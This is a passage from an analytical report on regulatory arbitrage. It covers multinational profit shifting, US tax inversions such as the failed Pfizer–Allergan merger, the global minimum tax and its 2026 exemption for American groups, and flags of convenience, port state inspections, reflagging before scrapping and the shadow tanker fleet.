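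Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2025), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, followed American companies through 2020. After the Act, the share of their profits booked abroad fell by 1–5 percentage points, to about 27%. But about half of the profits booked abroad were still in havens, the same share as before.

A few companies produced most of the change. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues read the annual reports of 23 large firms whose foreign share of profits had dropped by more than 20 percentage points. At six of them (Alphabet, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft, Nike and Qualcomm), the share clearly or very probably dropped because the company had moved intellectual property back to the United States. Alphabet, for example, stopped licensing its intellectual property from Bermuda at the end of 2019 and began licensing it from the United States. Without these six firms'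 moves, the foreign share of American corporate profits would have been 2.8 points higher in 2020.

Even this may overstate the reform's effect, because Alphabet would probably have had to change its tax structure anyway. In 2020 Ireland finished closing the "Double Irish", a loophole that had let companies like Alphabet book income in Irish subsidiaries that were taxable in Bermuda. The reform may still explain why Alphabet's intellectual property went to the United States rather than to another haven.

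The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In Gidron and colleagues' figures, American multinationals shifted between 48% and 52% of their foreign profits every year from 2016 to 2020. The drop came in 2021, just after the period Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues cover and three years after the new rates took effect. Companies may have needed that long to reorganise. But by then the Irish loophole had closed and governments were agreeing on the minimum tax, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the American reform caused.

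### The dispute over double counting

The best-known objection to estimates of this kind comes from Blouin and Robinson (2020), who argue in *Double counting accounting* that influential ones are too high because researchers misunderstood how US statistics treat affiliates that a parent owns indirectly. Suppose an American parent owns a Dutch holding company, which owns an Irish company that earns $100 million. The Dutch company records the Irish profit as income from its investment. A researcher who adds up the "net income" of both affiliates gets $200 million of haven profit, although only $100 million was earned.

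Tørsløv and colleagues accept that this series double counts, but reply that they use a different one, "profit-type return", which leaves out income that an affiliate receives from owning other companies. In the example, it would show $100 million in Ireland and nothing in the Netherlands. Clausing (2019) agrees that net income double counts, but warns that subtracting this investment income seems to lose some genuine shifting between foreign countries, so profit-type return could be too low. According to Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues, about 45% of American firms' foreign profits are in havens when measured by profit-type return, and about 55% when measured by an alternative series that they treat as an upper bound.

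I think the reply answers the specific charge, but the objection has a broader form. Blouin and Robinson (2023) told the US Senate that accounting standards affect any data on multinationals' income by country. A series can count every dollar once and still assign some to the wrong country. American records show more profit in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands than those countries' own records do. Tørsløv and colleagues trust the American figures, partly because these match what other countries report. They also correct figures from havens such as the Cayman Islands, which leave their offshore sector out of the relevant statistics. Without these corrections, the 2015 total falls by 18%, to $507 billion.

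The choice of local firms as a benchmark matters about as much. If foreign firms are more profitable because they are larger and more productive, some of their excess profit isn't shifted. Roughly doubling the benchmark to allow for this gives an estimate of $506 billion. When Tørsløv and colleagues make every cautious assumption at once, the total drops to $369 billion, or 22% of foreign profits. The opposite assumptions give $740 billion, or 43%.

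The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the study mistakes tax competition between developed countries for avoidance, since Ireland, the Netherlands and others openly offer low rates on income from patents. This is a fair point about who deserves the blame, but it does little to undermine the measurement. When a patent's profit moves to Ireland and the researchers stay in California, the profit has still moved without the activity that produced it.

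### Other estimates

Garcia-Bernardo and Janský's *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2023) uses the reports that large multinationals must now file on their profits and taxes in each country. These reports can also double count profits, which the researchers had to correct for. They estimate that companies shifted over $850 billion in 2017, somewhat above Gidron and colleagues' figure of $732 billion for that year. An older calculation by Clausing gives $1,076 billion for 2012, but the EU Tax Observatory's *Corporate tax avoidance* describes it as a simple extension of American results to other countries. Estimates of the tax that governments lose vary more, from $80 billion to $280 billion a year, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*, which presents Robinson's side of the dispute.

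Earlier studies of company accounts seemed to imply much less profit shifting, because reported profits responded only modestly to tax rates. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský think those studies were wrong to assume that a one-point difference in tax has about the same effect at any tax rate. In their data, profit per employee is about $30,000–50,000 in countries with effective tax rates above 10% and rises very steeply below that. Countries under 10% receive 85% of the shifted profit. Once a group has paid lawyers to set up a structure, using it to shift another million dollars costs little, so it may as well choose a country with almost no tax.

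Even with a third of foreign profits moving to havens, profit shifting is small relative to the world economy. Forstater (2018), a sceptic about the more dramatic claims, notes that the profits of multinationals' foreign subsidiaries are only about 3% of world GDP and that the disputed tax revenue is a few tenths of a percent. Tørsløv and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this, putting the revenue lost in 2015 at about 0.24% of world GDP.

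### Paper profit, staff and plant

Companies mostly move paper profit to tax havens. American multinationals booked about half of their foreign profits in havens in the years around the 2017 tax reform, but Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues find that only 4–9% of their foreign employees and 18–23% of their foreign tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, were there. Both shares were stable from 2015 to 2019. In places that companies use mainly to book profit, such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, affiliates made $2.2 million per employee in 2019 and paid tax at 1.4%.

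In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's tax-competition model, a higher tax drives out capital. The model needs a correction for profit shifting, where the government loses the tax but keeps most of the factories and jobs. An estimate of how easily profits move is therefore weak evidence of how easily an AI laboratory would move.

Some real activity does move. The 18–23% of tangible assets is not trivial, though much of it is in places like Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands, where companies also run ordinary operations. Groups that pass money through European havens need at least some real business there to satisfy anti-avoidance rules. The way the American reform calculated its new tax on foreign income also gave companies some reason to put physical assets in low-tax countries.

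A more serious complication is that firms may keep their plants in high-tax countries partly because they can shift the profit out so cheaply. Tørsløv and colleagues acknowledge that better enforcement could push more physical capital to low-tax places, but their estimates of lost revenue leave this response out. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (2022) includes it, modeling how a tax reform can change where companies produce as well as where they report profit. Staff and plant show low mobility in these statistics, but the firms had an easier way to escape the tax, and more of them might move if governments closed it.

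## Rule changes and responses: tax inversions and the global minimum tax

When a government closes one way around a tax, companies may start paying the tax or look for another way around it. Annual estimates of shifted profit seldom show which they did. Companies' responses to American rules on corporate inversions are easier to trace, because each rule change has a date and companies publicly announce large mergers.

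In an inversion, a US company puts itself under a foreign parent, often only on paper. In the simplest version, it sets up a subsidiary in Bermuda, and its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in that subsidiary. The Bermuda company becomes the US company's parent, while the group keeps the same offices, staff and shareholders.

Until 2018 the United States taxed a group with an American parent at 35% on its worldwide profits, though the group could put off the tax on most foreign profits until it brought them home. A group with a foreign parent generally owed US tax only on what it earned in the United States. After an inversion, the new foreign parent could also use internal loans to shift profit out of the US company (earnings stripping), but shareholders owed capital gains tax when they exchanged their shares for shares in the new parent.

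The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) compares companies' accounts for the years before and after inversions between 1994 and 2014. Among companies with positive income in both years, reported tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18%, an average saving of $45 million. On average, US tax fell by about $65 million and tax elsewhere rose by about $20 million, which suggests that the companies were also moving American profits abroad. Results varied widely, and some companies' tax rates went up.

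### From Bermuda to Ireland and the UK

In a wave of inversions in the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies such as Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand moved their legal residence to Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which have no corporate income tax. These companies typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically move capital or jobs abroad, according to *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021).

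Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code. Under it, the tax treatment of the new parent depends on how much of it the US company's former shareholders own:

| Former US shareholders' stake in the new parent | US tax treatment |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | The parent counts as a US company, so the inversion saves nothing |
| At least 60% but less than 80% | The parent counts as foreign, but the group loses some of the tax benefits |
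| Less than 60% | The parent counts as foreign, and section 7874 does not apply |

When a company moves to Bermuda only on paper, its old shareholders own 100% of the new parent, so the move fails the 80% test. The law ended such moves but left two other routes open.

One was an exemption for groups with "substantial business activities" in the new parent's country, which Congress did not define. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Inversions*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) at first accepted 10% of the group's employees, assets and sales as enough. In 2009 it withdrew that assurance and began judging each case on its facts. In the next few years the insurer Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan used the exemption to move to the UK. In 2012 the IRS set a fixed threshold of 25% of employees, assets and income, which few multinationals could meet in any one foreign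 country.

The other route was to merge with a foreign company big enough to dilute the American shareholders. A US company worth $100 billion needed a partner worth just over $25 billion to bring its shareholders' stake below 80%. In 2012 the manufacturer Eaton merged with Cooper, an Irish company about a third of its size, and Eaton's shareholders kept 73%. Cooper had itself moved its legal home out of the United States before the 2004 law. Eaton expected the merger to save $535 million in 2016, of which $165 million would come from lower taxes. Like this merger, the later inversions typically had a business case as well, which makes them harder to classify as arbitrage than the moves to Bermuda.

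Host countries also changed their rules. The UK stopped taxing most foreign profits of its companies in 2009 and cut its corporate tax rate to 20% by 2015. Marples and Gravelle note that EU rules on free movement prevented the UK from adopting an anti-inversion law, and think this may have pushed it towards lower taxes. The UK thus became more attractive to American companies while the US was trying to stop them from leaving, much as models of tax competition would predict.

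The companies that announced inversions in 2014 had combined assets of $319 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office, more than the combined assets of all the companies that had inverted in the previous 30 years. The Treasury could not change the 60% and 80% thresholds, which are in the statute, but it could change the calculation used to apply them. In September 2014 it said it would disregard passive assets, such as bank deposits, that made the foreign partner larger, and unusual dividends that made the US company smaller before a merger.

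The Treasury also decided to tax "hopscotch" loans as dividends. After an inversion, the US company still owned its old foreign subsidiaries and would owe tax if they paid it a dividend. To avoid this tax, a subsidiary could lend the money directly to the new foreign parent, hopping over the US company.

The drug company AbbVie then abandoned its $54 billion purchase of Shire, and the fruit company Chiquita dropped its merger. The medical device maker Medtronic kept its deal but gave up its plan to pay for it with foreign earnings. Burger King completed its merger with the Canadian chain Tim Hortons that December. Other companies looked for bigger partners, so that their shareholders would own less than 60% of the merged company and section 7874 would not apply at all.

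### Pfizer and Allergan

In November 2015 the American drug company Pfizer announced a $160 billion merger with Allergan and a move to Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders would own about 56% of the combined company, which was below even the lower threshold, so the company would have kept the full tax benefits of a foreign parent. Pfizer had a lot to gain, since in 2012 it already held $73 billion of foreign earnings that the United States had not yet taxed.

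Allergan was big enough for the purpose only because it had absorbed several American companies. In 2013 Actavis, an American drug maker, merged with the Irish firm Warner Chilcott and became an Irish company, and its shareholders kept 77% of the combined company. Actavis then bought Forest Laboratories in 2014 and the original Allergan, whose name it took, in 2015. Each purchase paid for with new shares made it a larger partner for the next American company that wanted to leave.

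On 4 April 2016 the Treasury issued a rule against these serial acquisitions. When a US company merges with a foreign one, the calculation now leaves out the foreign company's shares that come from buying American companies in the previous three years. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, estimated that this would raise the Pfizer shareholders' stake from 56% to roughly 70%. Out of every 100 shares in the combined company, that means disregarding about 20 of Allergan's 44:

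56 / (56 + 24) = 70%

Pfizer's shareholders would still have owned 56% of the combined company, but for tax purposes the merger now fell between the two thresholds, so the company would still have counted as foreign but received fewer of the tax benefits. Pfizer withdrew two days later. No rule prohibited the merger, and Pfizer's chief executive had defended it for other reasons, such as access to new markets and Allergan's patents. If those reasons had been enough, the companies could have merged anyway and paid the extra tax.

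*Anti-Inversion Rules, the Pfizer-Allergan Merger, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce’s Challenge* reports that Allergan's chief executive felt "blindsided" and accused the Treasury of targeting the company's merger with Pfizer. The IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018) denies that the rule targeted the deal and describes it as a response to a general practice. The timing makes this denial hard to accept fully, although the rule applied to everyone.

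The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In September 2017, well over a year after the merger had collapsed, a federal court in Texas struck down the temporary version of the rule because the Treasury had not first invited public comment. The judge found nothing wrong with the rule's substance, since Congress had authorised the Treasury to "treat stock as not stock". A final version took effect in July 2018.

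### Separating the rules from the tax cut

Inversions had become rare by the time Congress cut the corporate tax rate in December 2017. People tend to credit either the Treasury's rules or the tax cut for the decline, depending on their politics.

Counts of inversions depend on the definition. The Congressional Budget Office's definition includes any merger that makes a US company foreign while its shareholders keep more than half of the combined company, so it would include the Pfizer-Allergan deal. Section 7874 would not have covered that deal until the Treasury changed the ownership calculation. In a 2012 report cited by Marples and Gravelle, the *Wall Street Journal* counted ten companies that had inverted since 2009, six of them within about a year. In 2014, more than a dozen companies were considering inverting. Between the April 2016 rule and the tax cut, Marples and Gravelle name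 only three new plans to move a headquarters abroad. Two of those were mergers in which each side's shareholders would own about half. They name two more plans around or after the tax cut. The insurer Assurant changed its merger to keep its headquarters in the United States, and the car-parts maker Dana's deal fell through. These are cases that reached the press, so the true numbers may be higher.

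Spending also fell. Irish companies spent $176 billion acquiring American businesses in 2015, $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. This is a rough measure because it includes ordinary takeovers. The 2015 figure probably includes Actavis's purchase of the original Allergan, which was not legally an inversion because the American company's shareholders ended up with a minority stake.

Inversions declined before the lower rate took effect, so the rate can't have caused the decline directly. Reuters' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average* (2017) dates the end of the wave to 2015 and attributes it to the regulatory crackdown. The expectation of a tax cut may have contributed later. Pfizer's chief executive said in August 2017 that big deals were generally on hold while Congress considered reform. Despite the crackdown, the Congressional Budget Office still expected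 in September 2017 that further inversions, along with more profit shifting, would reduce tax revenue over the next decade.

From 2018 the two causes are much harder to separate, because the 2017 law itself contained new penalties for inverting. For example, companies owed a one-off tax of 8% or 15.5% on their old foreign profits, but one that inverted within ten years would owe 35%. Foreign acquisitions of US firms were about 25% lower in 2018 and 2019 than in the two previous years, while American acquisitions of foreign firms rose by 50%. An analysis cited by Marples and Gravelle attributes this to other parts of the 2017 law. Marples and Gravelle also point out that a rate cut alone could stop inversions only by matching the lowest rate abroad, which might be zero. The Treasury's rules probably explain most of the decline up to 2016, and both causes may explain why inversions did not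 return.

The companies that stayed did not necessarily pay more tax on their foreign earnings. American multinationals were still shifting about half of those earnings to havens in 2020, according to the national-accounts estimates. Moving a patent to a subsidiary was still cheap, even though the rules had made it unattractive to move the parent company.

### How the global minimum tax works

Anti-inversion rules make it more expensive to exploit a difference in tax rates, while a minimum tax shrinks the difference. The global minimum tax, also known as Pillar Two, requires multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million to pay at least 15% tax in every country where they book profit. More than 60 countries had adopted it by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

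For each country, the group divides the tax it paid there by its profit there. If the result is below 15%, it owes a top-up:

top-up = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − exclusion)

The exclusion is an allowance based on the group's payroll and tangible assets in that country, so real business there reduces the top-up.

The imaginary shoe company saved $20 million a year by charging its French subsidiary $80 million for the use of a trademark held in a zero-tax country. Its saving would shrink if the group were large enough for the minimum tax to apply. If a small office in the haven gave it a $2 million exclusion, the group would owe 15% of the remaining $78 million, or $11.7 million, because its effective rate there is zero. The annual saving would fall to $8.3 million. The scheme would still save money because the 15% minimum is below France's 25% rate.

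Three charges determine which government gets the $11.7 million, and they apply in this order:

- **Domestic top-up tax.** The haven can collect the money itself.
- **Income inclusion rule.** If the haven has no such tax, the country of the group's parent company collects the top-up from the parent.
- **Undertaxed profits rule.** If neither of them collects, other countries where the group operates divide the top-up among themselves.

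If enough other countries have the rules, the shoe company owes $11.7 million whatever the haven does. If the haven stays out, other countries collect the money and the company's tax is no lower. So even a government that cares only about its own revenue has reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax. Countries then have much less reason to compete by cutting tax rates below 15%.

This depends on the last two charges, because a haven has no reason to fear that another country will collect the top-up if that country has agreed not to.

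### The side-by-side agreement

The United States has had its own minimum tax on companies' foreign profits since 2017, and it objected to other countries applying theirs to American groups. Milin and Georges report in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that members of Congress and the Trump administration threatened punitive tax and trade measures. Here a government made the threat on its companies' behalf. In June 2025, the G7 group of large economies issued a statement on how the American and global systems should coexist.

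On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations had agreed to let the US tax system operate "side by side" with the global minimum tax. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the deal as mainly a response to American concerns. The central exemption takes up seven of the agreement's 88 pages, according to KPMG's *Update on Global Minimum Tax Framework* (2026).

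For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American ultimate parent can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The law firm Weil (2026) notes that the exemption covers all the operations a group controls, at home and abroad. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, so Ireland can still tax an American group's Irish profits up to 15%. Other countries can apply for the same exemption for their own groups, but so far only the United States has qualified. To qualify, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a substantial domestic minimum tax and a broad tax on foreign profits.

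Milin and Georges, writing for an American group that campaigns on corporate tax, show why the American minimum tax is weaker than the global one. Suppose a company makes $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it owes $15 on the untaxed profit. The American system combines the profits and taxes from both countries, so the company has paid $20 on $200, or 10%. With a 15% minimum it would owe another $10, and the actual American rate is slightly lower, at 12.6–14%. If the company had paid $30 in the first country, its average rate would already be 15%, and in this simplified example it would owe no top-up on the untaxed profit.

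The exemption for American groups gives havens back some of their reason not to adopt a domestic top-up tax. If a haven has no such tax, no other country can apply the two backstop charges to American groups there, and the American tax may collect little. Wolters Kluwer thinks the case for adopting a domestic top-up tax is now less compelling, and that the agreement has undermined the premise of the undertaxed profits rule. The agreement has also made having an American parent an advantage, roughly the reverse of the situation that produced inversions. A foreign group can't get the exemption just by owning an American holding company, because the test applies to the group's ultimate parent.

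The agreement also lets countries keep more of their tax incentives. A credit for research or manufacturing would normally lower a group's effective rate and so increase its top-up tax. Groups can now ignore this effect for qualifying incentives up to a cap, which is usually 5.5% of local payroll or of depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is greater. Governments can therefore still compete through tax, but mainly for activity that involves staff and physical assets. Milin and Georges object that this favours rich countries, which have larger payrolls and more factories.

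In the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026), secretary-general Mathias Cormann called the agreement "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation" and said it would protect countries' tax bases and reduce complexity. Milin and Georges call the American exemption "a regrettable and unnecessary setback", but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax or to a trade conflict. They believe the worst of tax competition is over because dozens of countries, including many former havens, now have domestic minimum taxes. That seems right for now, but most of those countries adopted the taxes when the backstop charges still covered American groups. The participating countries have promised to review the results by 2029 and act if they find serious distortions.

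### Implementation in 2026

Countries have to write the exemption into their own law. A British minister endorsed it on 7 January, and RegFollower reports that the government planned to include it in the next Finance Bill, effective from the start of 2026. The European Commission said in a notice on 12 January that member states could apply it under the existing EU directive, though Wolters Kluwer questions whether a notice is a sufficient legal basis. Milin and Georges add that some countries' constitutions may rule out a retroactive exemption, so American companies could still owe some tax there for 2026.

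The OECD has already had to address new ways around the rules. A country could collect the top-up tax that some companies would otherwise owe elsewhere by designing a tax that falls only on those companies. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) describes guidance from September under which such taxes generally do not count towards the 15% minimum. Countries will also start reviewing one another's minimum-tax laws, which until now each had assessed for itself.

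Ireland's Finance Bill adopts the American exemption from 1 January 2026 but keeps the domestic top-up tax on American groups, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Ireland could have dropped that tax and competed for those groups again with its ordinary 12.5% rate, but it would have given up revenue. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the government expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. A small island with no large multinational operations to tax would have less to lose by not adopting the minimum tax.

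## Ship registers and port inspections: flags of convenience

Panama, Malta and Bermuda, among other places, offer a legal home to ships as well as companies. But a ship that changes its flag still visits ports, where inspectors can check whether it is safe.

Every merchant ship must register in a country, which becomes its flag state (UK *Shipping fleet statistics*, 2026). On the high seas, generally only the flag state has authority over the ship. The flag state certifies that the ship is safe, sets the size and qualifications of the crew, applies its labour law on board and decides how to tax the ship. An owner who dislikes these rules can register the ship in another country. Switching requires some fees and paperwork, but the owner loses almost no revenue because most customers will hire the ship under either flag.

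### How open registries grew

An open registry, which trade unions call a "flag of convenience", is a ship register that accepts foreign-owned ships. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s to avoid American wages and crewing rules. Two passenger liners changed flag in 1922 partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and American companies have run it for most of its history.

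UNCTAD's *World shipping fleet and services* (2025), a chapter of the UN trade agency's yearly review, describes open registries as having minimal nationality requirements and offering some benefits to shipowners. On 1 January 2025, Liberia had 17.4% of the world's carrying capacity, Panama 15.2% and the Marshall Islands 12.5%. The tonnages in UNCTAD's table confirm the total of 45.1%, so the 46.5% given in a news summary, *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, is wrong. A year later the three had about 44%, according to the tonnages in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). In *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, the German shipping institute ISL bases the figure in the title on the ten largest open registries.

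Shipping has moved its legal home on a larger scale than any other industry in this report. About 70% of the world's shipping tonnage is registered outside the owner's country, according to UNCTAD. The share is 88% for Greek owners, 84% for Japanese, 77% for American and 61% for Chinese.

Some owner countries responded by competing with flags of convenience. In the late 1980s Norway and Denmark opened second, "international" registers with looser rules on crews, to give their shipowners less reason to leave. These registers now hold 0.8% and 1.0% of world tonnage. In 2025 the United States was reportedly considering its own international register in the US Virgin Islands.

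### The genuine link

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and a 1958 treaty used the same phrase, but neither treaty defines the link or specifies what happens if it is missing. The 1982 convention lets each state set its own conditions for registration, and a state that suspects another of neglecting its ships may only report the facts to that state and ask it to investigate.

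In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, in a case about the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had arrested. It held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't treat a registration as invalid because the link is weak. A 1986 UN convention tried to make the requirement more specific, for example by asking for nationals among the owners or crew, but too few countries ratified it for it to enter into force.

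A strict reading of the "genuine link" requirement would have worked like the 25% threshold for tax inversions, which required a company to do real business in its new country. Without that strict reading, a ship can legally belong to a country it never visits.

### Inspection in port

Under port state control, a country can inspect any ship in its ports, whatever flag the ship flies, because the ship is in that country's territory. European governments organised these inspections jointly in 1982 through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), a few years after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany. The Tokyo MoU does the same for Asia and the Pacific. Inspectors board a ship, check its certificates and condition, and if the defects are serious enough, detain it until the owner makes repairs.

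Port inspectors mostly enforce international treaties. The main safety and pollution conventions and the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 include a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which prevents owners from escaping the rules by registering in a country that hasn't ratified them. A port state that has joined one of these treaties must hold visiting ships to the treaty's standards, even if their flag states have not joined. The treaty therefore works like a market-access condition, because whether a ship must comply depends on where it trades.

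How often a ship is inspected can determine whether neglecting its maintenance pays. Suppose neglect saves the owner $200,000 a year. Inspectors board the ship twice a year, each time with a 30% chance of finding the defects and detaining it, and a detention costs the owner $400,000 in repairs and lost hire. The expected cost of neglect is 2 × 0.3 × $400,000, or $240,000 a year, so it doesn't pay. If the ship trades where inspectors board it only once every two years, the expected cost falls to $60,000 a year and neglect does pay. Changing the ship's flag affects neither result unless inspectors take flags into account.

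The Paris MoU sorts flags into White, Grey and Black lists by their ships' detentions over three years, leaving out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. It uses a flag's record to help decide how soon and how thoroughly to inspect each ship. The US Coast Guard also rewards good records. Eligible Greek cargo ships can receive fewer inspections in American ports because of their flag's record, according to PortNews' *Greek flag clinches triple quality status across Paris, Tokyo and US regimes* (2026). An owner who picks a badly run register therefore saves money on standards but can expect more inspections.

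### Where the large open registries rank

The 2025 lists have 40 White flags, 19 Grey and 10 Black, according to sofokleous10.gr's *Paris MoU* (2026). Liberia, Panama, Malta and Cyprus are White, as are Greece, Norway and Japan. Cameroon, Tanzania and Belize are Black. Open registries can do well by this measure, but the measure is lenient.

The Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 7% as its benchmark. To make the White List, a flag with N inspections must have fewer detentions than

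0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The square-root term allows for chance, so a flag needs a rate clearly below 7%. Panama has recently been on both sides of this threshold.

| Flag and period | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | White List limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2023–2025 | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | about 28 |
| Panama, 2023–2025 | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | about 369 |
| Panama, 2022–2024 | 5,854 | 390 | 6.7% | about 377 |

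Panama missed the White list by about 13 detentions on the earlier figures, but is now on it. The overall detention rate in the region was about 4% in these years, so Panamanian ships were still detained considerably more often than average, and about twice as often as Greek ships. Some of the difference may be due to the ships' age and type rather than how well the flag state supervises them.

According to PortNews' *Panama returns to Paris MoU White List*, Panama's maritime authority says that to recover, it inspected risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports, tightened its checks on ships applying to join, and supervised owners and survey companies more closely. The authority said the result made its register more competitive. Competition between registers seems to have pushed standards up here, rather than causing a race to the bottom. But during 2025 Panama's tonnage fell by about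 6% while Liberia's rose by about 5%, though owners may have had other reasons to prefer Liberia.

### Reading detention figures

Detention rates are hard to compare across regions or years, because inspectors don't choose ships at random. *India Detains 64 Foreign-Flagged Ships In 2025* (Debroy, 2026) summarises an official report on 607 first inspections of foreign ships in Indian ports. Inspectors detained 10.5% of them, against 4.18% in the Paris MoU region in 2025. Indian ports may receive worse ships, or their inspectors may be stricter or better at choosing ships that are likely to fail.

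Comparisons within one system are more informative. In the Indian figures, inspectors detained 25 of 169 ships over 20 years old (15%), 35 of 340 aged 10 to 20 (10%), and 4 of the 98 younger ships (4%). They detained 11 of 36 oil tankers (31%) but only 14 of 268 bulk carriers (5%), which carry goods such as grain and ore. Age and type evidently matter a lot, so a register that attracts old tankers will look bad even if it supervises them properly.

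Detentions are also rising. The rate in the Paris MoU region rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.03% in 2024. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* describes a report in which port detentions rose by about 70% over five years, with no increase in inspections. An ageing world fleet could explain part of this, since the average ship is more than three years older than a decade ago. Better targeting of inspections would also raise the rate, even if no ship had become less safe. To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow individual ships from one inspection to the next, or have inspectors board some ships at random.

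Port inspections find problems that a study of flag states' paperwork would miss. In late 2025 the Paris and Tokyo inspectors ran a joint campaign on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between ports. MarineLink's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that most ships had the required documents, but that inspectors often found treatment systems out of order or crews who didn't know the procedures.

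Strict standards may also fail to spread in shipping because companies can often split their fleets by route. Bradford's condition for a strict standard to spread was that firms can't cheaply split their product by market. UNCTAD expects shipping companies to respond to the port fees the United States announced in 2025 for Chinese-built ships by moving those ships to other routes. An owner could likewise send its best ships to Europe and its worst to ports with fewer inspectors, which would make European coasts safer but might not make the fleet as a whole any safer.

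### Reflagging before scrapping

Shipbreaking is among the most dangerous jobs in the world. Workers often cut up ships with basic tools while exposed to asbestos, explosions and toxic residues. The EU requires ships under its members' flags to be scrapped at a yard on its approved list. In 2025 the list had 43 yards, none of them in South Asia. Yet Bangladesh, India and Pakistan accounted for 84% of the tonnage scrapped worldwide in 2024, according to UNCTAD.

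The owner of an EU-flagged ship can escape this rule by changing the flag shortly before the last voyage. Owners commonly sell old ships to a middleman known as a cash buyer, who registers the ship under a cheap flag and delivers it to the beach. Suppose a South Asian yard will pay $2 million more for the ship than an approved yard in Türkiye, and a new flag costs $50,000. The owner and the middleman then have $1.95 million to share. The ship won't need access to European ports once it is scrapped, so the threat of inspection there no longer deters reflagging. According to ISL, European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, but only 16% of the fleet flies a European flag, so many of them don't need to reflag.

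Annual register figures are a poor measure of how common last-minute reflagging is, because they record each ship under the flag it has on the day of the count. Measuring the practice requires tracing the flag history of each scrapped ship.

Another part of the same EU regulation has worked better. It requires every ship that calls at an EU port, whatever its flag, to carry an inventory of the hazardous materials on board. UNCTAD's *Legal issues and regulatory developments* (2025) cites an estimate that the regulation has led 30,000 ships to carry a certificate or statement for such an inventory. That is far more ships than the EU's registers contain. The inventory rule applies during a ship's working life, while its owner still needs access to EU ports, but the yard rule applies only after that need has ended.

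Since June 2025 the Hong Kong Convention has applied to scrapyards in member countries as well as to ships under those countries' flags. The yards need official authorisation and may accept only ships that meet the convention's requirements. Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, which do about 90% of the world's ship recycling, have all joined, so an owner can't avoid the convention just by changing flags. But its standards are weaker than the EU's, and owners who want to scrap ships in South Asia still have a reason to leave an EU flag as long as the EU approves no yards there.

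### The sanctions-evading tanker fleet

The "shadow fleet" carries oil for countries under sanctions, above all Russia and Iran. It consists mainly of ageing tankers with unclear owners and often no proper insurance. By May 2025, sanctions aimed at this fleet covered about 3% of the world's ship tonnage. A year later, the Ukrainian government's register listed 1,404 vessels in Russia's shadow fleet, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says*.

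These ships may flag-hop, which means registering somewhere new each time a register expels them or a government sanctions them. This may be lawful in itself. UNCTAD cites reporting that the average time between a sanction and a change of flag fell by half in 2025. They may also evade the rules outright by claiming a flag without valid registration, using forged papers or papers from a company that only pretends to run a country's register.

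Flying a false flag can also expose a ship to boarding, because Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if it has reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. In June 2026 the British navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, and British authorities set out to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. According to *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), from FleetLeaks, a website that tracks sanctioned ships, the analytics company Windward then found that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil for two months.

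Many tankers moved to the Russian flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) counts 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivering Russian oil in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 120 to 48. These counts need not contradict Windward, which looked only at ships loading Russian oil. False flagging may still be growing elsewhere. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that it continues to spread as operators look for new ways to avoid detection.

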